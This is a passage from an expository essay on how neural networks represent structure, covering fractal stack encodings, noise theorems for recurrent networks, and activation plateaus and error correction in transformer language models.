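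The reconstructor turns k numbers back into two vectors of k numbers. A terminal test then checks whether each vector is the code of a single word category. If it is, decoding stops there. Otherwise the reconstructor splits the vector again.

Pollack trained the compressor and reconstructor together, as one network that had to reproduce its 2k inputs after squeezing them through k hidden units. The hidden pattern for "old dog" is part of the input for "the old dog", so the training examples changed as the weights did. The training error also measured only one compression and one reconstruction at a time. Deeper trees are decoded correctly only if each reconstructed vector is close enough to the original to recover its parts.

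In the first experiment, a network with k = 10 learned seven trees. It gave similar vectors to phrases of the same type, although it had no information about phrase types. It could represent only 32 trees beyond those it had learned. A larger network with k = 16 learned propositions such as "Pat thought that John knew that Mary loved John", and could represent all 16 propositions of the form "X loved Y" for four people. Pollack then trained a separate network to turn the vector for "X loved Y" directly into the vector for "Y loved X". After training on 12 of the 16 cases, it converted the other four correctly. That is a very small test, but the vectors must have recorded who loved whom in a form that another network could use without decoding the tree.

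RAAM never scaled to large sets of trees. Brandeis University's *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* attributes this partly to the terminal test, which in the main experiments treated a vector as a word if every number in it was above 0.8 or below 0.2. Decoding stops too early if a compressed phrase happens to consist of such extreme values, and it continues past a word if one number in the word's code comes back as 0.7.

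The network would still need precision with a better test. Pollack considers the smallest case, in which the compressor turns two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. The reconstructor then maps a line segment onto a curve in a square, and the curve has to pass close to every pair of numbers that the network stores. A curve that comes within 0.01 of every point in a unit square must be about 50 units long, because a strip 0.02 wide along the curve has to cover an area of 1. The reconstructor therefore stretches a segment of length 1 by a factor of 50 on average. Halving the permitted error doubles the stretching, and decoding a deep tree repeats the stretching at every level.

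### A stack held in one number

The same trade-off is easier to calculate for a stack, a list in which one can add (push) or remove (pop) items only at the top. Understanding nested clauses takes this kind of memory. In "the rat the cat chased died", the first verb, "chased", belongs to the most recent subject, "the cat".

Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, describe an encoding by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag that holds a stack of bits in one number s between 0 and 1. An empty stack is 0, and pushing a bit b replaces s with

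s/4 + (2b + 1)/4.

Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 gives 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.859375 in turn. Popping multiplies the number by 4 and removes the whole-number part, which is 1 if the top bit was 0 and 3 if it was 1. Here 4 × 0.859375 = 3.4375, so the top bit was 1 and the remaining stack is 0.4375, as it was before the last push.

A stack with 0 on top has a value between 0.25 and 0.5, and one with 1 on top has a value between 0.75 and 1. Within each of these intervals, the second bit splits the values in the same way at a quarter of the scale, and so on for deeper bits. The possible values therefore form a fractal, a set made of smaller copies of itself.

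The encodings of two stacks that differ only in the tenth symbol differ by 2/4¹⁰, or about 0.000002. Decoding has to amplify this difference because the encoding shrinks it. Each pop multiplies it by 4, so after nine pops it is 0.5 and the symbol is easy to read. A network that read the tenth symbol in a single pass, with outputs one unit apart, would need a Lipschitz constant of more than 500,000. Popping spreads the amplification over several steps, each with a constant of 4, much as writing out the running parity replaces one very sensitive computation with many less sensitive ones.

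The amplification also enlarges errors. A threshold of 0.625, halfway between the two intervals, tolerates errors of up to 0.125. An error of 0.0001 in the stored number is within that limit before it is amplified.

| Symbol being read | Pops so far | Difference between the two stacks | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |
| 4th | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| 6th | 5 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
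| 7th | 6 | 0.008 | 0.41 |
| 8th | 7 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 10th | 9 | 0.5 | 26 |

The sixth symbol can still be read correctly. At the seventh, an error of +0.41 makes a 0 look like a 1 but leaves a 1 readable. By the eighth, the error is larger than the whole range of values.

Each further symbol requires four times the precision, or two more binary digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so it can hold about 26 symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with two such stacks can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, but the proof assumes unlimited precision. The next section covers a theorem on how noise affects such memories.

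Popping repeatedly is chaotic in the sense defined earlier, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 4, or about 1.39. Pushing repeatedly has an exponent of −1.39. In a run where every push has a matching pop, the exponents average to zero, so a network can rely on tiny differences without being chaotic overall.

### Grammars on a triangle

*Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks* (Tabor, 2000) extends the idea to stacks with more symbols and more dimensions. With three symbols, each symbol has its own corner of a triangle, at (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the state starts at (0.5, 0.5). Pushing a symbol moves the point halfway to its corner. For example, pushing the symbol at (0, 0) moves the point to (0.25, 0.25), and then pushing the one at (0, 1) moves it to (0.125, 0.625). The reachable points lie on a fractal called the Sierpinski triangle, which has three large parts,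 one at each corner. The part containing the point identifies the top symbol, and popping that symbol doubles the point's distance from its corner.

Tabor proves that machines of this type recognise exactly the context-free languages, the class whose grammars can nest phrases inside phrases without limit. He also shows how to build such machines as networks, but does not try to train any. An encoding with more dimensions needs less precision. In Cristopher Moore's one-dimensional encoding, with three symbols, each push shrinks differences at least tenfold, so ten pushes shrink them by a factor of at least ten billion. If each symbol has its own dimension, each push only halves differences, so ten pushes shrink them by a factor of about 1,000. The required precision still grows exponentially with depth.

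In a physical device, popping would not exactly reverse pushing, so Tabor also examines the effects of a mismatch. His simplest machine counts by starting at 1, multiplying by one factor for every l and by another for every r, and accepting the string once the number is back to at least 1. With factors of 1/2 and 2, it accepts equal numbers of l's and r's, and with 1/4 and 2, it requires twice as many r's. If the second factor is slightly too large, say 2.014 instead of 2, the machine still counts correctly up to 99 l's and first accepts one r too few at about 100. For most mismatches the exact language is no longer context-free, but the machine behaves almost as before on short strings. Relying on fine differences therefore makes the machine fragile mainly on deep structures.

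A wide layer doesn't have to use a fractal if the stack's depth is limited. A state space of 768 dimensions could give each stack position its own coordinate, set to plus or minus 1/√768 so that every full stack lies at distance 1 from the origin. Stacks that differ in one bit are then 0.07 apart, whether the bit is at the top or the bottom. Pushing and popping shift the values by one coordinate, which neither shrinks nor stretches differences. The argument that structure must sit in ever finer differences therefore applies to structures that are deep relative to the number of dimensions. For shallower structures, whether it does depends on the encoding the network learns.

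### What trained networks do

Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, studied recurrent networks that learned to accept or reject strings. He defined a dynamical recognizer as a state space with a starting point, one transformation of the space for each symbol, and a rule that accepts or rejects the final state. A recognizer for balanced parentheses needs only one number, which starts at 1, halves at every left parenthesis and doubles at every matching right one. An unmatched right parenthesis sends the number to 0, where it stays. The recognizer accepts the string if the number ends above 0.75. After 20 left parentheses, the number is about a millionth.

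One of Pollack's networks learned parity from a few examples of up to five bits. He saved the weights after every pass through the examples and tested each version on long strings of ones. Up to pass 84, the output settled towards a single value as the string grew, so long odd and even strings gave nearly the same output. At pass 85, a small change in the weights made the output alternate between two values indefinitely. Pollack called this induction by phase transition.

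A calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each 1 reverses the state's deviation from its resting value and multiplies its size by 0.9. After 50 ones, only 0.5% of the deviation is left. If the factor is slightly above 1, the deviation grows until the activation function limits it, and strings with odd and even numbers of 1s stay separate at any length. So a network may separate all its short training strings but fail on long ones, and a tiny adjustment that raises the factor above 1 can fix this.

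Pollack also trained networks on seven small sets of strings published by Masaru Tomita. He expected each network's states to form a few clusters, one for each state of a simple machine. This happened in some networks, but in others the number of distinct states kept rising as he measured more finely. For one network the set of states had an estimated dimension of 1.4, which he took as good evidence of a fractal. He conjectured, but did not prove, that the complexity of a network's language depends on where the accept–reject boundary cuts this set. A cut between separate points or cycles would give a finite-state language, a cut through a self-similar region would give a context-free language, and a cut through a chaotic region would give a context-sensitive language.

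These fractals are weaker support for the view than they may seem, because the task did not require infinitely many states. Machines with at most five states can sort all of Tomita's examples. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained similar networks with two state units and counted the states needed to describe each network at two resolutions. For three of the seven networks, the count rose sharply at the finer resolution, in one case from 264 to 806, and the extra states remained even after 10,000 training passes. Another network needed more than 2,500 states on one pass and four on the next, after its weights moved a total distance of 0.004. Fine structure in a state space may therefore be an accident of how a small network fitted a few strings, and showing that a network uses such structure requires a task with unlimited nesting.

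Bodén and Blair trained networks, also with two state units, on such a task. The networks read strings of a's followed by equally many b's and had to predict when the b's would end. About 150 of 1,200 networks learned this for up to ten a's, and roughly 80% of those counted by oscillation. Each a moved the state to the other side of a fixed point and multiplied its distance from that point by about 0.68. The first b moved the state near a second fixed point, and each later b multiplied its distance from that point by about 1.42. The product of the two factors averaged 0.96, so the expansion nearly undid the contraction, as it does in the hand-built stack.

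After further training, the oscillating networks could count to 19 on average, and the best reached 29. Multiplying a distance by 0.68 nineteen times leaves less than a thousandth of it, so the networks did use quite fine differences. But they had learned a counter, which is simpler than a stack with several symbols. Balanced parentheses were much harder. None of 300 networks learned them from random weights. In the best configuration, 11 of 40 networks that could already count went on to succeed on a first set of test strings. Bodén and Blair note that people also lose track of deeply nested clauses, so a limit on depth need not count against such networks as models of human language.

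### Whether structured states need rules

The stack follows exact rules even though its states differ by millionths. In *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson (1994) take a more radical position. They propose that scientists should describe the mind's design using the mathematics of dynamical systems instead of algorithms. Structured mental states are then points on a landscape in state space, and the landscape's shape determines where each state leads. Transitions between these states need not follow rules stated in terms of their structure.

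According to Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, Horgan and Tienson accept that thoughts have parts and syntax, but hold that the generalisations about thought are "soft", with exceptions that no refinement can remove. For example, a basketball player's choice between passing and shooting depends on the positions and speeds of nine other players, how well each is playing, the time left and many other factors. Horgan and Tienson doubt that anyone could complete the list, even in principle.

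The syntactic argument is meant to show that a neural network can't work like this. Exact rules govern every unit, and further exact rules determine which activation patterns realise which representations. Together, these rules entail exact rules for moving from one representation to another.

Horgan and Tienson reply that different patterns can realise the same representation and lead to different results, so the representation alone doesn't settle what happens next. For example, Aizawa's own toy network has two input units, and the patterns 00 and 01 both mean "no dog is present", but the network flees on 01 and not on 00. Aizawa answers that an exact rule still exists: "if no dog is present, flee or do not flee".

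Aizawa is right that the network's behaviour never violates that rule, but the rule leaves out what decides the outcome, the difference between two states with the same content. Horgan and Tienson can fairly say that it is not the kind of rule cognitive science was looking for. How much this matters depends on how often nearby states with the same content lead to different contents. If they rarely do, ordinary rules describe the network well.

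They also reply that a list of every input with its output is too unsystematic to count as a set of rules. Aizawa responds that a finite table is a legitimate computer program. The usual mathematical test of tractability does not support them either, because it measures how the resources a computation needs grow with the size of the input, and a given network takes inputs of only one size. Continuously varying activations might let a network follow a function that no computer can calculate. Aizawa holds that even this function would be an exact rule, and he reports that Horgan did not want to base the argument on analogue representations.

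### Beliefs on a fractal in transformers

Fractal states also appear in transformers, where they serve a different function. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict tokens from processes with a few hidden states. An observer who knows such a process but sees only its tokens predicts best by tracking a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about which hidden state the process is in.

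In Mess3, the main example used by Shai and colleagues, the beliefs reached by all possible histories form a fractal. They used linear regression to look for this fractal in the 64-dimensional residual stream and found a plane in which the activations reproduced it closely. The match held for histories left out of the regression and disappeared when they shuffled the pairing of histories with beliefs.

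A calculation with one version of Mess3 shows what nearness means here. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses this version in one experiment. At each step, the process keeps its hidden state with probability 0.7 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.2. Token 0 belongs to the first state, and the calculation compares two histories that differ only in their first token.

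| Tokens after the first | Belief in first state if first token was 0 | Belief in first state if first token was 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0 | 0.735 | 0.513 | 0.222 |
| 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.695 | 0.093 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.034 |

The beliefs after the two histories move closer together, as two stacks do when both receive the same symbols, but here the difference also matters less and less for prediction. After four tokens, the probability that the next token is 0 is 0.438 for one history and 0.430 for the other. The probability of any future sequence is an average of its probabilities from the three hidden states, weighted by the beliefs, so no future event, however distant, can differ in probability between these two histories by more than 0.034. Because nearby states give similar predictions, later processing never has to amplify the difference,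 and a small error in the state causes only a small error in the prediction.

In the one-number stack, two states 0.000002 apart require opposite answers nine pops later. If a network were to predict the output of a process that used such a stack, the two stack contents would be different hidden states of that process. Knowing which one was present would put an observer at one of two corners of the space of beliefs, which are as far apart as beliefs can be. So the geometry of belief places histories close together only if their futures are similar, whereas the one-number stack does so if their most recent symbols agree.

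Piotrowski and colleagues examined how one-layer transformers construct the fractal. Attention adds up a contribution from every earlier token, each pointing towards one corner of a triangle. In the version above, a token's weight is multiplied by 0.55 for each position further back, so a token ten positions back has about 0.25% of the weight of the current one. The sum forms a fractal slightly different from the fractal of correct beliefs, because it treats the tokens as independent evidence. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, warps it into the correct one. The stack is also a sum with weights that shrink at every step, but in Mess3 a token's influence on the future fades at the same rate as its weight.

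Transformers can keep states distinct even when those states agree about the next token. Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third determined by whether they differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. Distances between the transformer's states matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers. The last layer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next token.

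All of these processes are small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The regression shows that the beliefs are present in the activations, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them to update its predictions. Mess3 also lacks the nesting found in text, where an opening bracket can determine a token hundreds of positions later. An optimal predictor of brackets needs a separate hidden state for every nesting depth. Shai and colleagues expect ordinary language to require more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress the geometry. If the compression brought two histories with different futures close together, later processing would have to stretch them apart again, as it does with the stack.

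## The view that reliable processing needs discrete regions

A process that amplifies small differences amplifies small errors by the same factor, so a network that runs for many steps needs to remove errors before they grow. Digital electronics treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and pushes each voltage back towards the middle of its range. On this view, reliable neural networks similarly erase small differences within regions of their state space.

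Later processing can't use a difference that has been erased. Two theorems about noisy machines show how severe this limitation can be.

### Why noise leaves finitely many states

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen (1997) consider a machine whose state is a point in a bounded part of d-dimensional space. Each input symbol moves the state, and random noise then displaces it. The machine recognises a language if, for some ρ > 0, it accepts every string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ρ. The noise must spread each state over a continuous range, with a probability density that varies smoothly apart from a limited number of breaks.

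Maass and Orponen prove that such a machine recognises only regular languages, however weak the noise is. A regular language is one that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can recognise. The language of balanced parentheses nested to any depth is not regular.

Noise turns each state into a probability distribution over possible states. Suppose the distributions for two histories overlap so much that no test can accept one with a probability at least 2ρ higher than the other. Any further symbols put both distributions through the same steps, which can't make them easier to tell apart. Accepting one history and rejecting the other after the same continuation would require acceptance probabilities at least 2ρ apart, so the machine can't do it, and the two histories count as one state. Noise also smooths every distribution, and in a bounded space only finitely many smooth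 distributions can differ from one another by more than a fixed amount, so the machine has only finitely many distinguishable states.

For example, let the state be a number between 0 and 1, and let the noise shift it by up to 0.0001 in either direction, with every shift equally likely. Noise spreads each state over a range 0.0002 wide. If two states are 0.000002 apart, like the two stacks in the previous section that differ in their tenth symbol, their ranges overlap by 99%, and the best possible guess about which state the machine was in is right 50.5% of the time. Amplification doesn't help, because it widens the ranges by the same factor as the distance between them.

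A bounded space can hold infinitely many separate regions. For example, the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are all separate, and they all fit between 0 and 1. Maass and Orponen point out that Casey's 1996 proof for bounded noise wrongly assumed that only finitely many could fit. Noise does make the number finite, because it gives every region a minimum size. In the earlier example, each cloud is 0.0002 wide, so at most 5,000 fit side by side. A machine that tolerates some mistakes can use overlapping clouds and have more states, but still finitely many.

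The converse also holds if the noise is bounded, meaning that it can't move any activation by more than a fixed amount. Maass and Orponen prove that for every regular language, there is some level of bounded noise at which a recurrent network can recognize the language without error. Discrete regions are a natural way to achieve this. Each automaton state gets a region wider than the noise, and each step moves all the points in one region to near the middle of the next.

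### Why Gaussian noise erases the first symbol

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, although large displacements are very rare. Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with such noise can't recognise even the set of strings that begin with 0. An automaton can do this by remembering a single bit until the string ends.

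Gaussian noise can move the network from any state to near any other in a single step. Each step therefore has at least some fixed probability c > 0 of acting as a reset, which makes the new state independent of the old one. The probability that r steps pass without a reset is at most (1 − c)^r, so symbols read before those steps can't change the acceptance probability by more than this. If the network must be right at least 75% of the time, earlier symbols have to change that probability by at least 0.5 to change the answer. With c = 0.01, the limit falls below 0.5 after 69 steps, so in longer strings only the last 69 symbols can decide the answer. In general, these networks recognise exactly the languages in which a fixed number of final symbols decides the answer for all but finitely many strings. For example, they can recognise "ends with 0" but not "begins with 0".

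The theorem allows c to be small, and a network with discrete regions can make it extremely small. Suppose a unit stores the first symbol as +1 or −1. Each step adds Gaussian noise and then returns the unit to the nearer of the two values. The table compares this unit with one that keeps the noisy value and has its sign read at the end.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of a flip per step, with correction | Steps until the bit is right only 75% of the time, with correction | The same, without correction |
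|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 million | 55 |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²² | 220 |

At a billion steps per second, 4.5 × 10²² steps take about 1.4 million years. The theorem is still correct, because the bit is eventually lost, but the last row is also the best argument for discrete regions. Correction at every step makes a memory that would last 220 steps effectively permanent. Correction works well only if the regions are wide compared with the noise.

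The restriction doesn't apply to feedforward networks, which have a fixed number of layers and no loop. Maass and Sontag show how to make these networks reliable under the same noise without adding units, by multiplying all the weights by a large factor. Each unit's input is then much larger than the noise and pushes the unit to a flat end of its activation function. A single pass through a transformer is feedforward in this sense.

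### What finite inputs and digital storage change

Both theorems concern strings of unlimited length. If a task has a maximum string length, an automaton can list all the strings it should accept, so the task is regular, and it also meets Maass and Sontag's stricter condition. Neither theorem therefore rules out any such task. Their proofs still matter because they relate the amount of noise to how many states a network can keep apart and how long it can remember them.

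Digital storage weakens the theorems further. A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network of fixed size is a finite automaton even without noise. Twenty units with 32 bits each have 2⁶⁴⁰ possible states, too many for the limit to matter in practice. Rounding errors also have a maximum size relative to the number being rounded. They are the same whenever the computer repeats the same operations in the same order, so the argument about random resets does not apply to them. A language model also performs a kind of rounding when it chooses a token, and it keeps its earlier output as exact tokens.

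Physical noise is therefore a weak reason to expect discrete regions in a network that runs on a digital computer. Discrete regions could still be useful against other errors, such as those from imperfectly learned weights, unfamiliar inputs, or interference between features stored in superposition.

### Noise in training turns units into switches

A unit with a smooth activation function can act as a switch if it saturates, meaning its input falls where the function is nearly flat. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 and about 0.01 at an input of 3, so noise of 0.1 in the input changes the output by about 0.1 near 0 but only about 0.001 near 3.

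Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, used noise to push units into this range. They trained recurrent networks of 20 tanh units on nine regular languages, including Tomita's seven, and on adding numbers digit by digit. Training also penalised large weights, which pushes the units' activations towards 0, where noise does the most damage. To avoid this conflict, they multiplied each unit's noise by its previous activation, so a unit whose activation had been near 0 received almost none.

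After training, a few units in each network were active, always close to +1 or −1, and the rest stayed near 0. On Tomita's third language, a network used four active units, and its states formed eight tight clusters. From any point in a cluster, a given symbol always led to the same next cluster. Oliva and Lago-Fernández merged equivalent clusters and obtained the smallest possible automaton for the task, which has five states. When they pushed states out of their clusters with random perturbations, the states converged to the centres of the correct clusters within a few symbols.

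The networks were trained on strings of at most 100 symbols and made no mistakes on strings of a million. One of the languages consists of strings that begin with b and end with a, so the network has to remember the first symbol until the end. Maass and Sontag's theorem excludes this language, but a saturated unit can retain the symbol for well over a million steps. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita's third language, and much earlier on the language that depends on the first symbol. The LSTM differs in architecture as well as noise, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the noise.

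All of these tasks need only a few states. A network that counts nested clauses by halving a distance would lose its count under the same noise. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce discrete states where they are sufficient, but not that they are the best solution for every task.

### Kolen's objection

In the early 1990s, researchers began extracting automata from trained networks, typically by dividing the state space into regions and recording which region followed which. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that this procedure can produce an automaton even when the network does not work like one.

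Kolen's first example is a recurrent network with three tanh units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, some points gave A and others gave B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole set of states that the network visits. Two states should count as the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. In this network, even a tiny region contains states that later give different outputs. The extracted machine's next state therefore seems random, although the network is deterministic.

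Kolen also showed that the choice of regions can determine how complex a system appears. Suppose an observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left (l) or the right (r). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The strings from wheels of all speeds form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions instead of two, the strings form a context-sensitive language, which belongs to a more complex class.

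Oliva and Lago-Fernández's results largely answer the first part of this objection. Their networks formed clusters without an imposed grid, each symbol sent a whole cluster to one other cluster, and perturbed states returned. Clusters alone would not have been enough, because points in the same cluster can later diverge. Kolen's point about the choice of regions is harder to answer, and it also applies to language models. Whether a region looks stable depends on which output the experimenter measures and what size of change they treat as small.

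### Flat stretches and jumps in transformers

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such regions in transformers with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts and recorded the last token's state after the first layer for each. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replacing its recorded state with blends that moved in small steps towards the second prompt's state. For each blend, they measured how far the final layer's output had moved from its original value.

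One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". The model's top prediction was "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second. The output barely changed at the start of the path, changed sharply near the middle and barely changed after that. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus.

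They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts. In models with random weights, the output changed at an almost constant rate along the path. The jump became sharper as training progressed and was sharper in larger models. An untrained model has the same architecture as a trained one, so the architecture alone does not produce plateaus.

A ReLU network is linear within each of a huge number of small regions called polytopes, and stable regions seem to be much larger. Janiak and colleagues found that a path between two different prompts usually crossed one sharp boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. They did not measure the size or number of stable regions directly. They found similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

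For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in the same region. But they divided every distance by the total change along the path, so the curve doesn't show how large that change was. A straight line shows that the output changed at a steady rate, but not that the model ignored the difference between "mist" and "dust". If the model does respond steadily to that difference, then stable regions still preserve some fine differences, as the second view requires.

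### Which directions break a plateau

Superposition gives a network a reason to suppress small changes. Features in superposition do not lie at right angles, so each active feature also produces a small signal along many others. A network that computes with these features has to suppress the small signals while still responding to features that are actually active. It should therefore be more sensitive along feature directions than along other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) call this property feature-specific error correction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

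One experiment used last-token states from 30 short prompts at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. It rotated each state towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations moved that state very little, so this model has plateaus, at least under this kind of perturbation. A plateau is counted as broken at the angle where the movement exceeds half the largest movement that both directions in a pair can produce.

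Nobody knows the model's true features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used three kinds of candidate. The first kind is contrastive directions, the differences between average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second kind comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The third kind comes from MELBO, a search method that finds directions with a large effect on later layers.

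The test compares two directions with mixtures of them. Let x and y be the parts of a rotation along each direction, measured in units of the amount that breaks the plateau for that direction alone. The points where mixtures break the plateau then fit the curve

x^p + y^p = 1.

If p = 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same distance as a pure direction. If p is larger, the curve bulges outwards, and a mixture breaks the plateau at a greater distance. For an equal mixture, the distance is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the distance for a pure direction.

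| Directions | Median p | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The differences between randomly paired activations are the most informative control because they are built in the same way as the contrastive directions and reflect the same overall spread of activations, but the paired prompts do not share a concept. Contrastive directions gave different results from this control, which suggests that meaning matters, not just how activations vary. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. Contrastive directions also gave values above 2 in five other models.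 The MELBO result is weaker evidence because that method selects directions for their large effect.

The value of 2 matters because the response then depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions, so it can't favour a much larger number of features over all their mixtures. A value above 2 removes that restriction, but the measured effect is small. An equal mixture of two contrastive directions has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone, compared with 41% if each feature had a fully independent threshold.

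Part of the gap may exist because the candidate directions don't exactly match the true features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. However, that network is very different from a language model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report, from preliminary work, that searching for directions with a high p finds some that do not otherwise behave like features.

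### Correction, normalisation or dilution

Plateaus could have a simpler cause than error correction. The output of layer normalisation depends mainly on a vector's direction, and a straight path between two vectors passes closer to the origin in the middle, where the direction changes faster. For two vectors of equal length at right angles, the direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end. This would produce a mild S-shaped curve even without error correction.

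Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, avoided most of this effect by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. GPT-2 Large still had plateaus, and they became flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost identical curves. Normalisation is therefore not necessary for plateaus, though it may still contribute in ordinary models. The altered model began as a normal GPT-2, and its other parts may have learned to compensate for the missing normalisation.

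Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. Holding the attention outputs fixed along the path made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely. This result is consistent with error correction, but also with a process that doesn't correct errors.

Suppose two states are 1 unit apart after the first layer and their outputs are 20 units apart. Moving one state a tenth of the way toward the other changes it by 0.1. If no later layer responds to this change, the residual stream carries it unaltered to the end, where it is 0.5% of the distance between the outputs. The curve looks flat because the MLP blocks have pushed the two original states far apart, even though the small change is still present at its original size. Units that ignore a feature until it passes a threshold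 could produce both this pattern and a p above 2. They would usefully stop noise from spreading into further computation, but they would not remove it.

Experiments with artificial activations, which no text produced, give some evidence that layers do more than ignore changes. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built activations from sparse-autoencoder directions and found that they lacked the plateaus of real ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with random ones that had the same mean and covariance. They usually found a barrier, where a small move had a large effect, between two real activations, but generally not between two random ones. Barrier height separated the two kinds of pair well in all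 three models tested.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that many layers shortened artificial activations but lengthened real ones. To shorten a vector, a layer has to add another that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the same rate as real ones. This is the best evidence so far of active correction, but it shows only that unusual states come to grow at about the same rate as ordinary ones. Error correction like that of the one-bit memory requires a disturbed state to return to the region it came from.

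The barriers seem to affect what a model writes. Finlayson and colleagues pushed activations from English text along a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B continue in Chinese. They adjusted the strength of the push for each activation so that it landed at the flattest point of the neighbouring region. On text from a new source, the share of continuations in Chinese rose from 74.8% with the best fixed push to 77.9%. The gain is modest, and choosing a good strength for each activation could help even if the regions did not correct errors.

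A more direct test would add a small change to a real activation and track its absolute size through the layers, without dividing by the distance to another prompt. If the change were only diluted, it would keep roughly its original length, whereas active correction would shrink it and the MLP outputs would contain a component pointing against it. If deleting only that component made the later layers and the final output much more sensitive to the original change, the model would have been relying on the correction. Repeating the test along feature directions, mixtures and random directions would show whether the correction is specific to features. Using a model trained from the start without normalisation would rule out normalisation as the cause.

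## How close together distinct inputs end up

How sensitive a language model has to be depends on how far apart it places prompts that need different answers. One theorem about transformers shows that distinct prompts almost never share a last-token state. This seems to conflict with another theorem, which shows that some distinct prompts have states that are arbitrarily close.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

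In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models are injective with probability one, meaning that any two different prompts have different last-token states. The theorem assumes causal masking, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

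Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly around each point. The activation functions GELU and SiLU meet this condition, and all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use one of them or a variant. ReLU doesn't meet it, and the ReLU network in the first section gives BB the state (0, 0), as it would any other input made of two negative numbers.

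A toy model shows the idea of the proof. A is coded as 1 and B as −1, and the state is the single number w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. AB then has the state w₁ − w₂ and BA has w₂ − w₁, so their states are equal only if w₁ = w₂. These weights form a line in the plane of all possible weights. A line has no area, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution fall on it with probability zero.

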